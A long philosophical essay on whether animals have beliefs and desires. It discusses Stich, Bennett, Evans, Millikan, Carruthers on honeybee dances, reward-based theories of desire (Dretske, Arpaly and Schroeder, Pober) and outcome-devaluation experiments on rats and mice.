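People have many inner states that carry information and guide what they do but that hardly anyone would call beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called these states "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. For example, a native speaker can usually tell at once whether a new sentence is grammatical, without being able to say how. Suppose the speaker's brain does this by storing rules of grammar, including a rule r, and the speaker comes to believe that if r is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The speaker will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, even though their brain has stored r. A linguist who shared the speaker's belief about Chomsky and also explicitly believed r would probably draw that conclusion, even if r were false.

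Stich's other examples come from experiments on vision. Eckhard Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of the same face, one of them retouched to make the pupils larger. The men found the retouched face more attractive but generally could not find any difference between the pictures. Something in them must have registered the size of the pupils. If one of these men also noticed that the earlobes were larger in the retouched picture, and believed that the pupils were larger too, he could infer that several features of the face were enlarged. The state that registered the pupils does not let him draw this inference unless someone points them out and he forms the belief as well.

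Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Subdoxastic states are largely isolated from this network of beliefs, both in what they can lead to and in what can lead to them. Bela Julesz showed each of a person's eyes a pattern of random dots. The two patterns were identical except that he had shifted a patch sideways in one of them. People saw the patch in front of or behind the rest, so their visual systems must have measured the shift. Someone you trust could convince you that a dot had shifted on your retina, but being told this would almost certainly not put your visual system into the state that measures the shift.

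Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onward, and that whatever we use in inference is a belief. Stich is inclined to accept the first claim but rejects the second. If we called the retinal states beliefs, he says, we would need a new word for the states we now call beliefs, because the two work very differently. That seems right, so a critic of Dretske can accept that C takes part in some simple kind of inference. The question is how many other states C can combine with.

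Stich's examples also cast doubt on Dretske's view, as Lockery and Stich reported it, that proto-beliefs differ from human beliefs mainly in that people have many more of them. The stored rule of grammar is in the head of someone with thousands of beliefs but connects with hardly any of them. Giving the bird a thousand more proto-beliefs would not turn C into a full belief if each of them led only to its own movement. (Stich also thinks that people normally have conscious access to what they believe, but that is harder to test in a bird.)

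### One mechanism or many

An observer can't see which inferences an animal makes, so Jonathan Bennett proposed a rule for deciding from its behaviour when to credit it with thoughts. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he holds that we should not do so if a single mechanism explains the behaviour that the thoughts were meant to explain. For example, a thermostat has a switch that closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. This explains everything the thermostat does, so we don't need to say that it wants the room to be 68 degrees and does what it thinks will achieve this. Similarly, Bennett thinks that if we found one simple mechanism linking a fly's position to the direction of a chameleon's tongue, most of us would stop saying that the chameleon catches the fly by acting on a belief about where it is.

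A hunting animal may run, dig, climb or keep still in response to many sights, sounds and smells. Probably no single mechanism underlies all of these episodes and nothing else. But each time, the animal had evidence that a certain movement would get it food. When we say that it wants food and does what it thinks will get food, we describe a pattern we would miss if we looked only at its muscles and nerves. We can also predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, even if we can't predict how.

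Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, describes how to test whether an animal has a belief or only a fixed response. Suppose an animal calls whenever a black patch appears in the middle of a clear sky. It may have a fixed response to black patches, or it may think that there is a predator nearby and want to warn its group. To find out, we should vary the circumstances and see what else makes it call. If it calls in response to dozens of different sights and sounds, we should look for something simple that they share, such as a faint smell. If they share only that each gives the animal evidence of a predator, we have reason to say that it believes there is a predator nearby. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* gives the general rule that we should attribute a belief only if we need its content to say what the occasions have in common.

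Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this rule, a creature with only one way of catching flies could have no thoughts about catching them. Bennett replied that the rule allows such a creature to have these thoughts if enough different clues can lead to that one kind of movement. He accepted that a creature with one kind of clue and one kind of movement has no thoughts about flies, and said he would think worse of his theory if it implied otherwise. He also allowed for degrees, so that we have some justification for talking of thoughts when a creature has a few separate mechanisms, and much more when it has thousands.

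By Bennett's rule, the rat in the cage has no belief about the light if one learned connection explains all its presses. Fido the dog could satisfy the rule to some extent if he has learned to hide at several different signs that Clyde is drunk. But he still only hides, so his state would have nothing like the range of effects that Ludwig expects of a belief.

The rule is hard to fault as advice about evidence, since behaviour that a simple mechanism fully explains gives us no reason to add beliefs. But Bennett also says that in such a case the explanation in terms of beliefs is false. Dretske need not accept this. On his theory, the history of the link between C and the press makes C a belief, and we can't infer that history from the link's simplicity.

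### Recombining the parts of a thought

A state could combine with many others by having parts that also occur in other states. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this a condition on thought in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) and called it the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that John is happy, and who has the idea of being sad, must be able to think that John is sad. If they can also think about Harry, they must be able to think that Harry is happy. In general, anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, for any property G and any thing *b* of which they have an idea.

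The bird's C may well have no such parts. Suppose it means "a foul-tasting monarch". To meet Evans's condition, the bird would need separate ideas of monarchs and of tasting foul, and it would have to be able to think of a monarch as sleeping or of a beetle as tasting foul. Its training with butterflies doesn't require this, because a single state that responds to a certain wing pattern would be enough to make it turn away.

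States with parts also let an animal form many thoughts from a few ideas. An animal with ideas of ten places and ten kinds of food could form a hundred thoughts about which food is where. Without reusable parts, it would need a hundred separate states, and if each gained its content by recruitment, each would need its own training. A thinker that meets Evans's condition can understand a new combination the first time it comes up. This is one way to explain untrained actions, but Dretske would have to explain how learning produces the parts and not just the links between whole states and movements.

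In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley accepts that having concepts requires this kind of recombination but denies that acting for reasons does. An intentional agent can pursue one goal by several means, and if one fails, it can try another. What it does depends on its goal as well as on what it perceives. In Hurley's view, this is enough for an animal to have reasons of its own, even if it has only "islands of practical rationality" and can use those reasons only in certain contexts.

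One of Hurley's examples is an experiment by Sarah Boysen and her colleagues. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and the experimenters gave it the other dish. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the fuller dish, so they got less. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals the chimpanzees had learned, they pointed to the smaller number and got more. With real sweets in the dishes again, they went back to getting less. They could apparently act on the rule that pointing at less brings more, but only when choosing between symbols. If having a reason required being able to use it everywhere, they would have had no reason even in the trials they got right, which seems too strict.

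Melis and Monsó (2023) argue in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* that some animals besides humans are rational because they form and revise their beliefs in response to evidence, even if they cannot reflect on that evidence.

Hurley's proposal allows beliefs with a limited range of uses, but it is stricter than Dretske's conditions. If an animal has nothing but one learned link from a light to a lever, it has only one means to its end, so it is not an agent in Hurley's sense.

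### Signals that describe and direct at once

Ruth Millikan's work offers a different description of what the bird has. When a rabbit thumps the ground, the other rabbits take cover. The thump means both that there is danger and that they should hide, and a rabbit that hears it doesn't have to combine a belief about danger with a separate desire to be safe. Millikan calls representations that both describe how things are and direct what to do "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

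A belief only describes the world, so it must combine with a desire before it leads to any action. Someone who believes it is raining may take an umbrella, stay at home or bring in the washing, depending on what they want. In Millikan's view, combining beliefs with desires takes extra machinery that a simpler animal can do without.

C fits this description well. It occurs because a foul-tasting butterfly is there, or seems to be, and it makes the bird turn away. If C is a pushmi-pullyu representation, it can still be false, as when a viceroy triggers it, so it is more than the relay Ramsey took it to be. But the direction to turn away is part of C, which explains why C can't lead to different actions when the bird's desires differ. On this view, Dretske's theory may explain well how learning produces representations that both describe and direct, but something has to separate those two functions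 before there is a belief.

### The honeybee's dance

Millikan uses the honeybee's dance as an example. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight on a vertical surface in the dark. The angle between vertical and the bee's run through the middle of the figure corresponds to the angle between the expected direction of the sun and the food. In the northern hemisphere, a run 30 degrees to the right of vertical at midday indicates food 30 degrees west of south. The number of waggles indicates the distance. For Millikan, the dance both describes where the food is and directs the other bees to go there.

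Carruthers does not count an inborn routine or a habit learned by conditioning as evidence of a mind, so Dretske's account of the rat would not satisfy him. He requires that belief states be distinct from desire states, that both have structure, and that they interact in ways that depend on their contents. He argues that bees meet these conditions, because a bee can use the same information about where nectar is for two different journeys.

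| | Bee setting out | Bee going home |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the nectar | It is 200 metres north of the hive | It is 200 metres north of the hive |
| Belief about itself | It is at the hive | It is at the nectar |
| Desire | Nectar | The hive |
| Flight | 200 metres north | 200 metres south |

If this is right, the same belief leads a bee to fly in opposite directions depending on what else it believes and wants, which is a small example of what Ludwig asked for.

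A sceptic might say that the bee has a separate system for each task, such as scouting, going home, deciding whether to dance and following a dance. Carruthers calls this wildly implausible, because at least five systems would each have to repeat much the same calculations of direction and distance. This is a reason to doubt the sceptic's account, but it doesn't disprove it, because nervous systems may sometimes do similar work twice. Carruthers himself cites the hypothesis that human vision has separate systems for guiding movements and for informing thought.

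Another possibility is that tasting a dancer's nectar simply triggers a routine for flying wherever the dance indicates. Carruthers replies that bees ignore dances even for rich food if it is too far away, so they must weigh the food's value against its distance. But by his own standard, such weighing is not enough to show that bees have beliefs. An internal process in male crickets also takes account of their condition and the competition before they either sing to attract females or wait silently near a singer to intercept the females he attracts. Carruthers describes this as a complex trigger for inborn behaviour and does not treat it as sufficient evidence that crickets have beliefs. The case for bees is stronger because they use one piece of information for different goals.

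Experiments on a lake, which James and Carol Gould described in 1988, gave striking evidence that bees do more than follow instructions. The experimenters trained two groups of bees to visit weak sugar solutions at equal distances from the hive, one on a boat in the middle of the lake and one on the shore. They then made both solutions much stronger, and both groups danced when they returned. None of the bees that followed the dances for the boat flew out across the lake. As the experimenters moved the boat closer to the far shore, more and more of them flew to it, so they were not simply unwilling to cross water.

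A natural interpretation is that the bees compared the place the dance indicated with what they knew of the area, and rejected it because food does not grow in the middle of a lake. This would be an inference from two sources of information, which a bee following a flying instruction would not make. However, Wray, Klein and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Honeybees do not reject dances for 'implausible' locations* that bees do not reject such dances. If they are right, the lake case is not evidence of inference. But their result doesn't show that bees merely follow instructions, because a bee with a map might trust a dance over its own knowledge of the lake, as a person might follow a friend's surprising directions.

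Experiments that release bees in unfamiliar places have also had mixed results. Carruthers reports that Gould trained bees to visit a feeder and released them elsewhere, and that they flew directly to the food if there was a prominent landmark nearby. Other scientists could not replicate this directly. But Randolf Menzel and colleagues found that bees that had never foraged more than a few metres from the hive got home quickly when released much further away. These bees may have had a map, or they may have learned to associate each landmark with a direction home, which is closer to a set of indicator-response mappings.

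*Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provided better evidence. The researchers caught bees leaving the hive after following a dance, released them at distant places and tracked them by radar. A bee that knew only which way to fly and how far would make the same flight from the new starting point and end up in the wrong place. The bees first flew in roughly the direction the dance had indicated, but when they then searched, they tended towards the real location of the food. The researchers concluded that the dance gives bees both a flying instruction and a location that they can approach from elsewhere in familiar territory.

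This fits Millikan's view that the dance both describes and directs, but it suggests that a bee can use the description when the direction no longer helps. That partly separates the two jobs, but it doesn't show that bees can think about nectar in any way they like. Carruthers credits them with perhaps a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief, mostly about where things are. This falls far short of Evans's condition, but it would give a bee at least one of Hurley's islands.

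The bee's state for the location of the nectar is still a poor candidate for belief on Dretske's conditions. A bee's ability to read a dance is largely inborn, so we have no reason to think that rewards in its own lifetime gave the state control of its flight. The bee may also learn that a certain scent or colour signals nectar, and Dretske could count that as a belief even if all it did was make the bee land. Recruitment explains how a state came to guide an animal, but how many things the animal can do with the state depends on its connections to other states, and learning by reward is not the only way to get those connections.

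## Wanting something never yet obtained

The rat in the cage wants food, which it has had many times, but people also want things they have never had. Suppose Elena, who has never left Europe, wants to see Japan. She moves two hundred euros a month into a savings account, turns down a weekend in Lisbon because of the cost, and spends her lunch breaks comparing rail passes. No visit to Japan has ever rewarded anything she did. If wanting something means being receptive to it as a reward, it isn't obvious how her want could guide what she does.

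The case doesn't immediately refute Dretske, because a pure desire is a tendency, and an animal can have a tendency before anything has triggered it. If a rat would learn to press a lever when rewarded with sugar water, then by Dretske's definition it has a pure desire for sugar water, even if it has never tasted any. Elena might have a pure desire to see Japan in the same sense. If she went, the visit would strengthen the habits that got her there, and a year later she would be looking at flights again.

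But that tendency wouldn't explain why Elena is saving now. The rat's receptivity to food affects its behaviour because food has already linked the light to the lever. A visit that hasn't happened can't have linked Elena's payday to her savings account. A person can also have either the tendency or the want without the other. Her brother may have no wish to see Japan, although he would love it if he went, while Elena may be miserable from the day she lands, even though she wanted to go.

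### Desires derived from other desires

In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske allowed for derived desires as well as pure ones. An agent has a derived desire because of a more basic desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. If you want dinner and believe that the restaurant takes only cash, you will probably come to want cash. You need not have been rewarded with cash before, because the belief determines what you come to want.

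Most philosophers call such desires instrumental. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), there is relatively little mystery about where they come from. Someone who already wants *q* reasons, consciously or not, that *p* would make *q* more likely, and so comes to want *p*. Other things being equal, a rational person wants *p* more strongly the more they want *q* and the more useful *p* seems for getting *q*.

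Elena's saving fits this pattern. She wants to see Japan and believes she needs a plane ticket, so she wants a ticket. She believes a ticket costs nine hundred euros, which she doesn't have, so she wants to save. If an aunt gives her a ticket, she no longer has that reason to save.

A derived desire is different from a learned liking for whatever tends to come before a reward. A light that regularly precedes juice can come to affect an animal's brain in some of the same ways as the juice. Psychologists call the light a conditioned stimulus, and Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, warns against equating such stimuli with instrumental desires. Elena might similarly come to like seeing her account balance rise, and she might still like it after the aunt's gift. But her derived desire to save for a ticket depends on her belief that she still has to buy one.

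The derivation therefore presupposes at least simple means-end reasoning, since coming to want *p* because you want *q* and think *p* will lead to it is reasoning from an end to a means. This doesn't make Dretske's theory circular, because pure desires require no reasoning and an animal could be born with the ability to combine them with beliefs. But then recruitment doesn't explain that ability, which is a large part of the difference between Elena and the rat. For rewards to have taught it to Elena, they would have had to strengthen a general way of getting from any want and any relevant belief to a new want, but a reward strengthens the particular thing the animal did. Ludwig raised much the same problem about recruiting a belief for a role.

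It is also unclear where Elena's chain of derived desires begins. She may want to see Japan as a means to something she finds rewarding, such as novelty or her friends' admiration. But people can usually replace one means with another. If Elena wanted only novelty, Peru would do just as well, and she would go there if the fare were lower. If she wouldn't, she seems to want to see Japan at least partly for its own sake, which philosophers call an intrinsic desire.

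Some intrinsic desires may be inborn, such as those for food and gentle touches, but nobody is born wanting the Columbus Blue Jackets to win at ice hockey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that the origin of intrinsic desires is much more controversial than the origin of instrumental ones. Psychological hedonists say that we have only one intrinsic desire, for pleasure, and derive all our other desires from it. Dretske could likewise say that Elena is mistaken in thinking she wants Japan for its own sake, but we would need evidence of this from Elena, not just the fact that the theory requires it. Or he could say that she has acquired a new pure desire, but then he would have to explain how she acquired it without going to Japan.

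### Whether receptivity to reward can give a reason

In June 1990 a philosophy journal published a symposium on *Explaining Behavior*. It included Stich's paper on belief and two papers on desire, Michael Bratman's "Dretske's Desires" and Dennis Stampe's "Desires as Reasons".

Ludwig cites Stampe for the doubt that reasons, on Dretske's theory, can explain actions in every way we expect them to. We expect an explanation of an action to include both its cause and what the agent saw in it, which is what Davidson meant by rationalising an action. When Elena says that she is saving because she wants to see Japan, we learn what counts in favour of saving from her point of view. A receptivity to reward doesn't obviously give us this. Someone who has never smoked may know that nicotine would quickly reinforce smoking in them, but that doesn't give them any reason to smoke, and they have quite a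 good reason not to start.

A defender of Dretske can reply that Elena doesn't think about her own dispositions when she deliberates. She thinks about Japan, just as a hungry person thinks about lunch and not about being hungry. Almost any theory's description of what a desire consists of won't sound like a reason if we substitute it for the thing wanted. This reply is fair for a creature that can think about what it wants. But a pure desire doesn't require the rat to represent food at all, so it is hard to say what the rat finds appealing about pressing the lever.

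Stampe's own theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, suggests what he may have found missing. He held that to desire something is for it to appear good to you, much as a man across the street may look like Mikhail Gorbachev whether or not you believe it is him. If a trip to Japan appears good to Elena, we can understand why she thinks it worth saving for. But rats seem to want things, such as to get away from cats, without representing anything as good. Stampe's theory therefore explains Elena's desire but has difficulty explaining the rat's, while Dretske's has the opposite problem.

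The encyclopedia also cites Bratman's paper as one version of a broader criticism, that theories based on learning break the connection between desire and its familiar effects. If desire is what drives learning by reward, a creature could want sunny days just by representing sunshine and learning from it in the right way. It might never enjoy a sunny day, mind the rain or do anything to bring the sun out, and few people would say that such a creature wants sunny days.

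The same problem arises when two desires compete. Elena has saved nearly three thousand euros when her car starts to break down, and she can't afford both a replacement and the trip to Japan. On a theory based on learning, the stronger desire is the one whose apparent satisfaction would cause more learning. This might explain how a rat chooses between two levers it has already used, since it has learned a response to each and makes the one that was better rewarded. But Elena has never been to Japan or owned a newer car, so she has no such pair of responses. She has to compare two possible futures, and how much she would learn from each if it happened doesn't explain how she compares them now.

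Because Dretske's approach bases desires on learning, it does have the advantage of allowing a desire to stay the same while its effects on action vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that parents may do less for a child when they are sleepy or in a low mood, although they want the child to do well just as much as before. Elena might likewise be too tired all week to look at flights without wanting to see Japan any less. A theory that equates the strength of a desire with its power over action has trouble with such cases.

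According to its abstract on PhilPeople's *Dennis Stampe* page, Stampe's earlier paper "The Authority of Desire" (1987) is about Aristotle's claim that practical reasoning starts from desire. Stampe asks how it could, given the nature of desire and its objects. To be a starting point for deliberation, a desire must presumably also have an object definite enough to reason about. Elena knows that changing planes in Tokyo wouldn't give her what she wants, so she can work out that she needs a fortnight off work and somewhere to stay. The definition of a pure desire leaves such details open. The rat's reward might be getting a pellet or eating one, and training in which it eats every pellet doesn't show which. This is the same problem as with the monarch and the viceroy, but about what the animal wants.

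### Treating Japan as a reward

Timothy Schroeder turned Dretske's suggestion about desire and reward into a complete theory, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to desire P intrinsically is to constitute P as a reward. A reward, in their sense, is anything that triggers a particular kind of learning, so a person can receive one without effort.

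Schroeder reached this view by asking what in the brain causes the things we associate with desire. He concluded that the reward system, which releases the chemical dopamine, is the common cause of action, pleasure and some of our thought and attention, and that it also produces a learning signal. Carolyn Morillo had concluded that the activity of this same system was pleasure itself, so that desires were episodes of pleasure. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments suggesting that rats deprived of this system can still enjoy tastes, which favours Schroeder's view.

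The theory also explains why being disposed to do something isn't enough for wanting to do it. In an example of Warren Quinn's, a man turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can't say what the point is. He doesn't seem to want the radios on, and Arpaly and Schroeder can agree, because turning one on does not act as a reward for him. Pober mentions a changed version of the case as a fair worry about the theory. In this version, turning on a radio does act as a reward for the man but has none of the other usual effects of a satisfied desire. The worry is close to the earlier complaint about the creature that wants sunshine.

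To see what the theory says about Elena, we need to know how the reward system is supposed to work. It continually computes how much reward the animal is receiving and how much it can expect at the next moment. The system compares the two, and the difference is the learning signal:

learning signal = reward received now − reward predicted for now

When something turns out better than the system predicted, a positive signal raises the value stored for it, and when it turns out worse, a negative signal lowers that value. The signal can also become positive before any reward arrives, if something new leads the system to raise its prediction.

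Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues observed both kinds of signal in an experiment on monkeys, published in 1992. A monkey got apple juice if it pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first the monkeys pressed rather erratically, and their dopamine system became more active when they received the juice. Later they always pressed the left lever, and the activity came when the light blinked instead. Suppose the juice is worth 10 units. At the start of training, the prediction is 0, so the juice produces a signal of 10 − 0 = 10. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 10, which produces a signal of 10, and the juice then produces a signal of 10 − 10 = 0. The monkeys had nothing more to learn from the juice, although they presumably wanted it as much as ever. So if we measure the strength of a desire by how much learning its satisfaction causes, we have to allow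 for what the animal already expected.

Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part of the system that deals with reward received. On their view, Elena wants to see Japan if her brain is already organised so that perceiving herself there would help produce a learning signal. Pober compares this organisation to a light bulb wired to a switch, where the bulb and wiring are there even if nobody has ever turned on the light. Elena can therefore have the desire without ever having been to Japan.

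However, this makes what Elena wants now depend on how she would react once she got there. Pober gives two examples to show why this is odd. Marge has never tasted frog legs and feels sick at the thought of them. She tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Homer adored Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he finds it much too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along, while Homer hadn't wanted a Milky Way since he was a boy. Most of us would say that Marge began to want frog legs after she tried them, and that Homer did want the Milky Way he bought.

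Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Marge and Homer didn't know exactly what they wanted. Perhaps Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken, without realising that frog legs do, and Homer wanted a certain taste that he wrongly expected the bar to have. Similarly, if Elena finds Japan disappointing, she may have wanted quiet gardens and wrongly believed she would find them wherever she went. This answer is sometimes right, since people do discover on holiday that they had only wanted to get away from work. But it makes her desire to see Japan a derived one. Her saving then depends on her ability to reason from gardens to Japan and from Japan to a plane ticket, and the theory of reward doesn't explain that ability. Arpaly and Schroeder say that instrumental desires merely show a person's intrinsic desires working with their beliefs, which assumes that the two can already work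 together.

### Predicting that Japan will be rewarding

Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder were right to base desire on the reward system but chose the wrong part of it. On his Revised Reward Theory, to desire P is for your reward system to predict that P will be rewarding. Homer wanted the Milky Way because his reward system predicted a reward, even though the prediction was wrong. Marge didn't want the frog legs because hers predicted no reward from them.

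Pober's main argument is that desires typically cause us to try to get things, so they must be active before we have them. The system registers the reward from a cup of juice only when the monkey receives or drinks it, but it predicts the reward as soon as the light blinks. A desire can also exist while inactive, as when Elena is asleep, and Pober accepts that Arpaly and Schroeder are describing desires of this lasting kind. But he thinks an active desire is just a lasting one switched on, as a lit bulb is the same bulb that was there when it was off. So if active desires are active predictions, lasting desires must belong to the part of the system that makes predictions.

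Philosophers often say that we can't desire what we think is already the case, a principle that Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call the "death of desire". If this principle is right, Elena's desire to see Japan is over by the time she knows she has seen it. A reward that comes only with the visit would come too late to motivate her. Arpaly and Schroeder might reply that an active desire need not be the same state as a lasting one, because earlier rewards could have taught the system what to predict. This reply would work for Homer's desire for chocolate but not for Elena's, because she has had no earlier visits.

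Pober's theory explains her more naturally. A cheap fare appears on her screen, her reward system raises its prediction, and she feels a small jolt of excitement and opens the page. She already wants to see Japan, however she would feel once she got there.

But the theory has a problem with first-time wants too. According to Pober, a desire for P requires that the system already respond to cues that predict P, and it learns which cues to trust over many trials. The monkeys had many trials with the light and the juice, but Elena has had none in which a cheap fare led to Japan. Pober says his condition excludes only the few things we have no idea we will like. Elena has an idea that she will like Japan, but she got it from novels and a colleague's stories, so it may be only a belief. Pober insists that believing something will be rewarding is not enough for desiring it. Marge had a belief about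 frog legs, whereas Homer's watering mouth was a sign that his reward system was making a prediction.

He could answer that the reward system takes in representations of every kind, including thoughts, so it might form a prediction about Japan from Elena's pleasant experiences of other journeys, Japanese films and Japanese food. This is quite plausible for a keen traveller, but less so for someone who has never enjoyed travelling and wants to see the village her grandmother came from. If a belief about her grandmother can make the system predict a reward, we would like to know how, because that would explain much of her desire.

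Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected a view like Pober's, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies with a distinction from Bence Nanay between what a state represents and how we ought to use it. Someone might both believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and want it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, which will turn out true or false. If the morning is overcast, they should give up the belief but needn't give up the desire, and if they had a machine for controlling the weather, they should use it.

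This shows that a desire can have a content that is true or false. But on Pober's theory, the prediction is that P will be rewarding, which is different from P. If Elena sees Japan and hates it, her desire to see it is satisfied, but the prediction that seeing it would be rewarding was false. The system also corrects such predictions to fit the facts, as Homer's presumably did when he bit into the bar, and that is how we ought to treat beliefs. Perhaps the prediction both describes the world and directs action, like the rabbit's thump. It would then explain well why Homer reached for the bar, but it would be a doubtful example of a desire distinct from any belief.

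The two theories also disagree about addiction. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found changes in addicts' brains that Pober interprets as making the reward system constantly overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as an added influence on behaviour that isn't part of the desire, so they consider addicts less to blame for what they do. Pober identifies the desire with the inflated prediction, which means that the addict simply wants the drug very much and any excuse must have another basis. The findings don't settle the disagreement, because Berridge and Robinson don't think these brain structures compute expected and received reward. Lauria and Deonna count the idea that the reward system is the key to understanding desire among the "dogmas" of the subject.

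### What reinforced her, what would reinforce her, and what she is trying to do

People may mean any of three things when they say that an animal acts for a reward, and separating them makes these disputes easier to follow.

| | What reinforced the behaviour in the past | What would reinforce it now | What the agent is trying to bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry, trained rat presses the lever | Food | Food | Getting food, if it is trying to bring about anything |
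| Homer buys the bar | Milky Ways in his childhood | Not this Milky Way | Eating a Milky Way |
| Marge takes her first bite | Nothing to do with frog legs | Frog legs | Not upsetting her host |
| Elena saves | No visit to Japan | Perhaps a visit | Seeing Japan |

For a hungry rat, all three seem to be food, so the rat is a poor case for telling them apart. The first two differ once the rat is full, because food trained it to press but would no longer reinforce pressing. A pure desire depends on what would reinforce behaviour now, and it affects an animal's actions through what it has already reinforced. Arpaly and Schroeder also define desire by what would act as a reward now. Pober defines it by the system's prediction of reward, which is closer to what the agent is trying to bring about but still not the same. For example, Marge takes her first bite of frog legs because she has a further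 aim, although her system predicts nothing good from them.

An agent's goals also differ from what it feels drawn to. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that affective desires, which are bound up with pleasure, are distinct from goal states, though many philosophers confuse the two. Elena may long to visit Kyoto for years before she makes any plan to go. Once she has a plan, one of her goals will be to renew her passport, even though she doesn't long to do it.

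Her goal can also change without any new reward. Suppose Elena learns from an old letter that she has an aunt in Peru, and decides to go there instead of Japan. She keeps paying into the same account on the same day of the month, but she is now saving for a trip to Lima and will soon be asking about flights there. Her past rewards haven't changed, and a visit to Japan might still delight her. It is harder to tell whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of anything, but experimenters can get some evidence by making its food unappealing to it away from the lever.

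## Rats that stop working for food that has made them ill

To test whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of the food, experimenters make that one food repellent. They keep the rat hungry, because a change in hunger alone might switch a learned response on or off. They call this procedure outcome devaluation, and it has three steps.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that produces food pellets.
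2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some of the pellets and gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. It comes to refuse the pellets.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which now produces nothing, and the experimenter counts its presses.

If training only linked the sight of the lever to the movement of pressing, the rat should press as often as before, because the second step doesn't affect that link. If the rat presses because it wants the pellets and has learned that pressing produces them, it should press less.

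The test gives no food because a single bad-tasting pellet could teach the rat to stop pressing the lever, and might do so even if the rat had only learned to link a stimulus with a response. Without food, the rat can't learn during the test that pressing has a bad result. It has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are disgusting. Any rat will gradually stop pressing a lever that produces nothing, so the experimenter also needs a control group.

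In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) let hungry rats earn one food by pressing a lever and gave them a second food whatever they did. They then made the experimental group averse to the food it had earned and the control group averse to the free food. All the rats had eaten both foods and come to dislike one, but only the experimental group had lost its reason to press, and it pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. In the first experiment, the rats had received the two foods on different days. In the second, the foods alternated within each session, so the rats could not have told them apart by the day, and the result was the same.

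Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013) describe a version with two actions in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. A rat might learn to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. The experimenter lets it have as much as it likes of one, then offers the lever and chain together, without rewards. The rat tends to neglect the action that used to produce the food or drink it has just had its fill of. A general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions.

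These rats are a little like Nora, who stops going to the tea cupboard on the day she gives up tea. They act differently at the lever without any new training there, and an indicator-response mapping could not explain that change.

### How practice can remove the purpose

Christopher Adams found in 1982 that the effect depends on how long the rats have trained. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, note that researchers treat this persistence, in which a rat keeps working for pellets it would refuse to eat, as a defining mark of habit.

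Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) point out in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* that computer scientists draw a similar distinction between two ways of learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, say 10 for pressing, and corrects it only by acting again and seeing what happens. A model-based learner stores the information that pressing leads to pellets and works out the value of pressing when it has to choose. If the value of a pellet falls from 10 to −5, the model-based learner stops pressing at once, but the model-free learner keeps pressing until the results lower its stored value.

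How soon a habit forms depends on how rewards are scheduled as well as how many there are. Habits form sooner when food becomes available after varying lengths of time than when it depends on the number of presses. One explanation is that when food depends on time, pressing faster makes little difference to how much the animal gets, so it has less experience of getting more food by pressing more.

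*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments similar to Dretske's example, in which a rat gets food only while a light is on. In these experiments, rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only during a 30-second tone. Even after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they pressed less once the pellets had made them ill. When the lever works throughout a long session, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create a habit.

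The difference seems to depend on how predictable the food was. Pellets became available at random intervals that averaged 30 seconds, so about half the tones ended without one. Bouton's group compared these rats with others that could earn a pellet during every tone, and kept the total number of rewarded presses equal. Only the rats with the reliable tone formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing when its result no longer surprises them. That explanation is incomplete, because when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the cage, rats formed a habit whether or not food was certain. In Dretske's example, food follows a press whenever the light is on, so that rat will probably form a habit if it trains for long enough.

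*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen. The researchers held each mouse's head still so that future studies could follow the same neurons while a habit forms. The 27 mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, when the drink became available about every 30 seconds, some mice had two daily sessions and others had seven. Before each test, the mice could drink one flavour freely for 45 minutes. They then had ten minutes with a lever that produced nothing. The mice with less training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other one, while the mice with more training pressed about as often in both cases.

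The researchers then reversed the effect of pressing. The drink now arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait. The mice with more training pressed more than the others, and so got less to drink. But when the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to habits, these mice became sensitive to both changes again.

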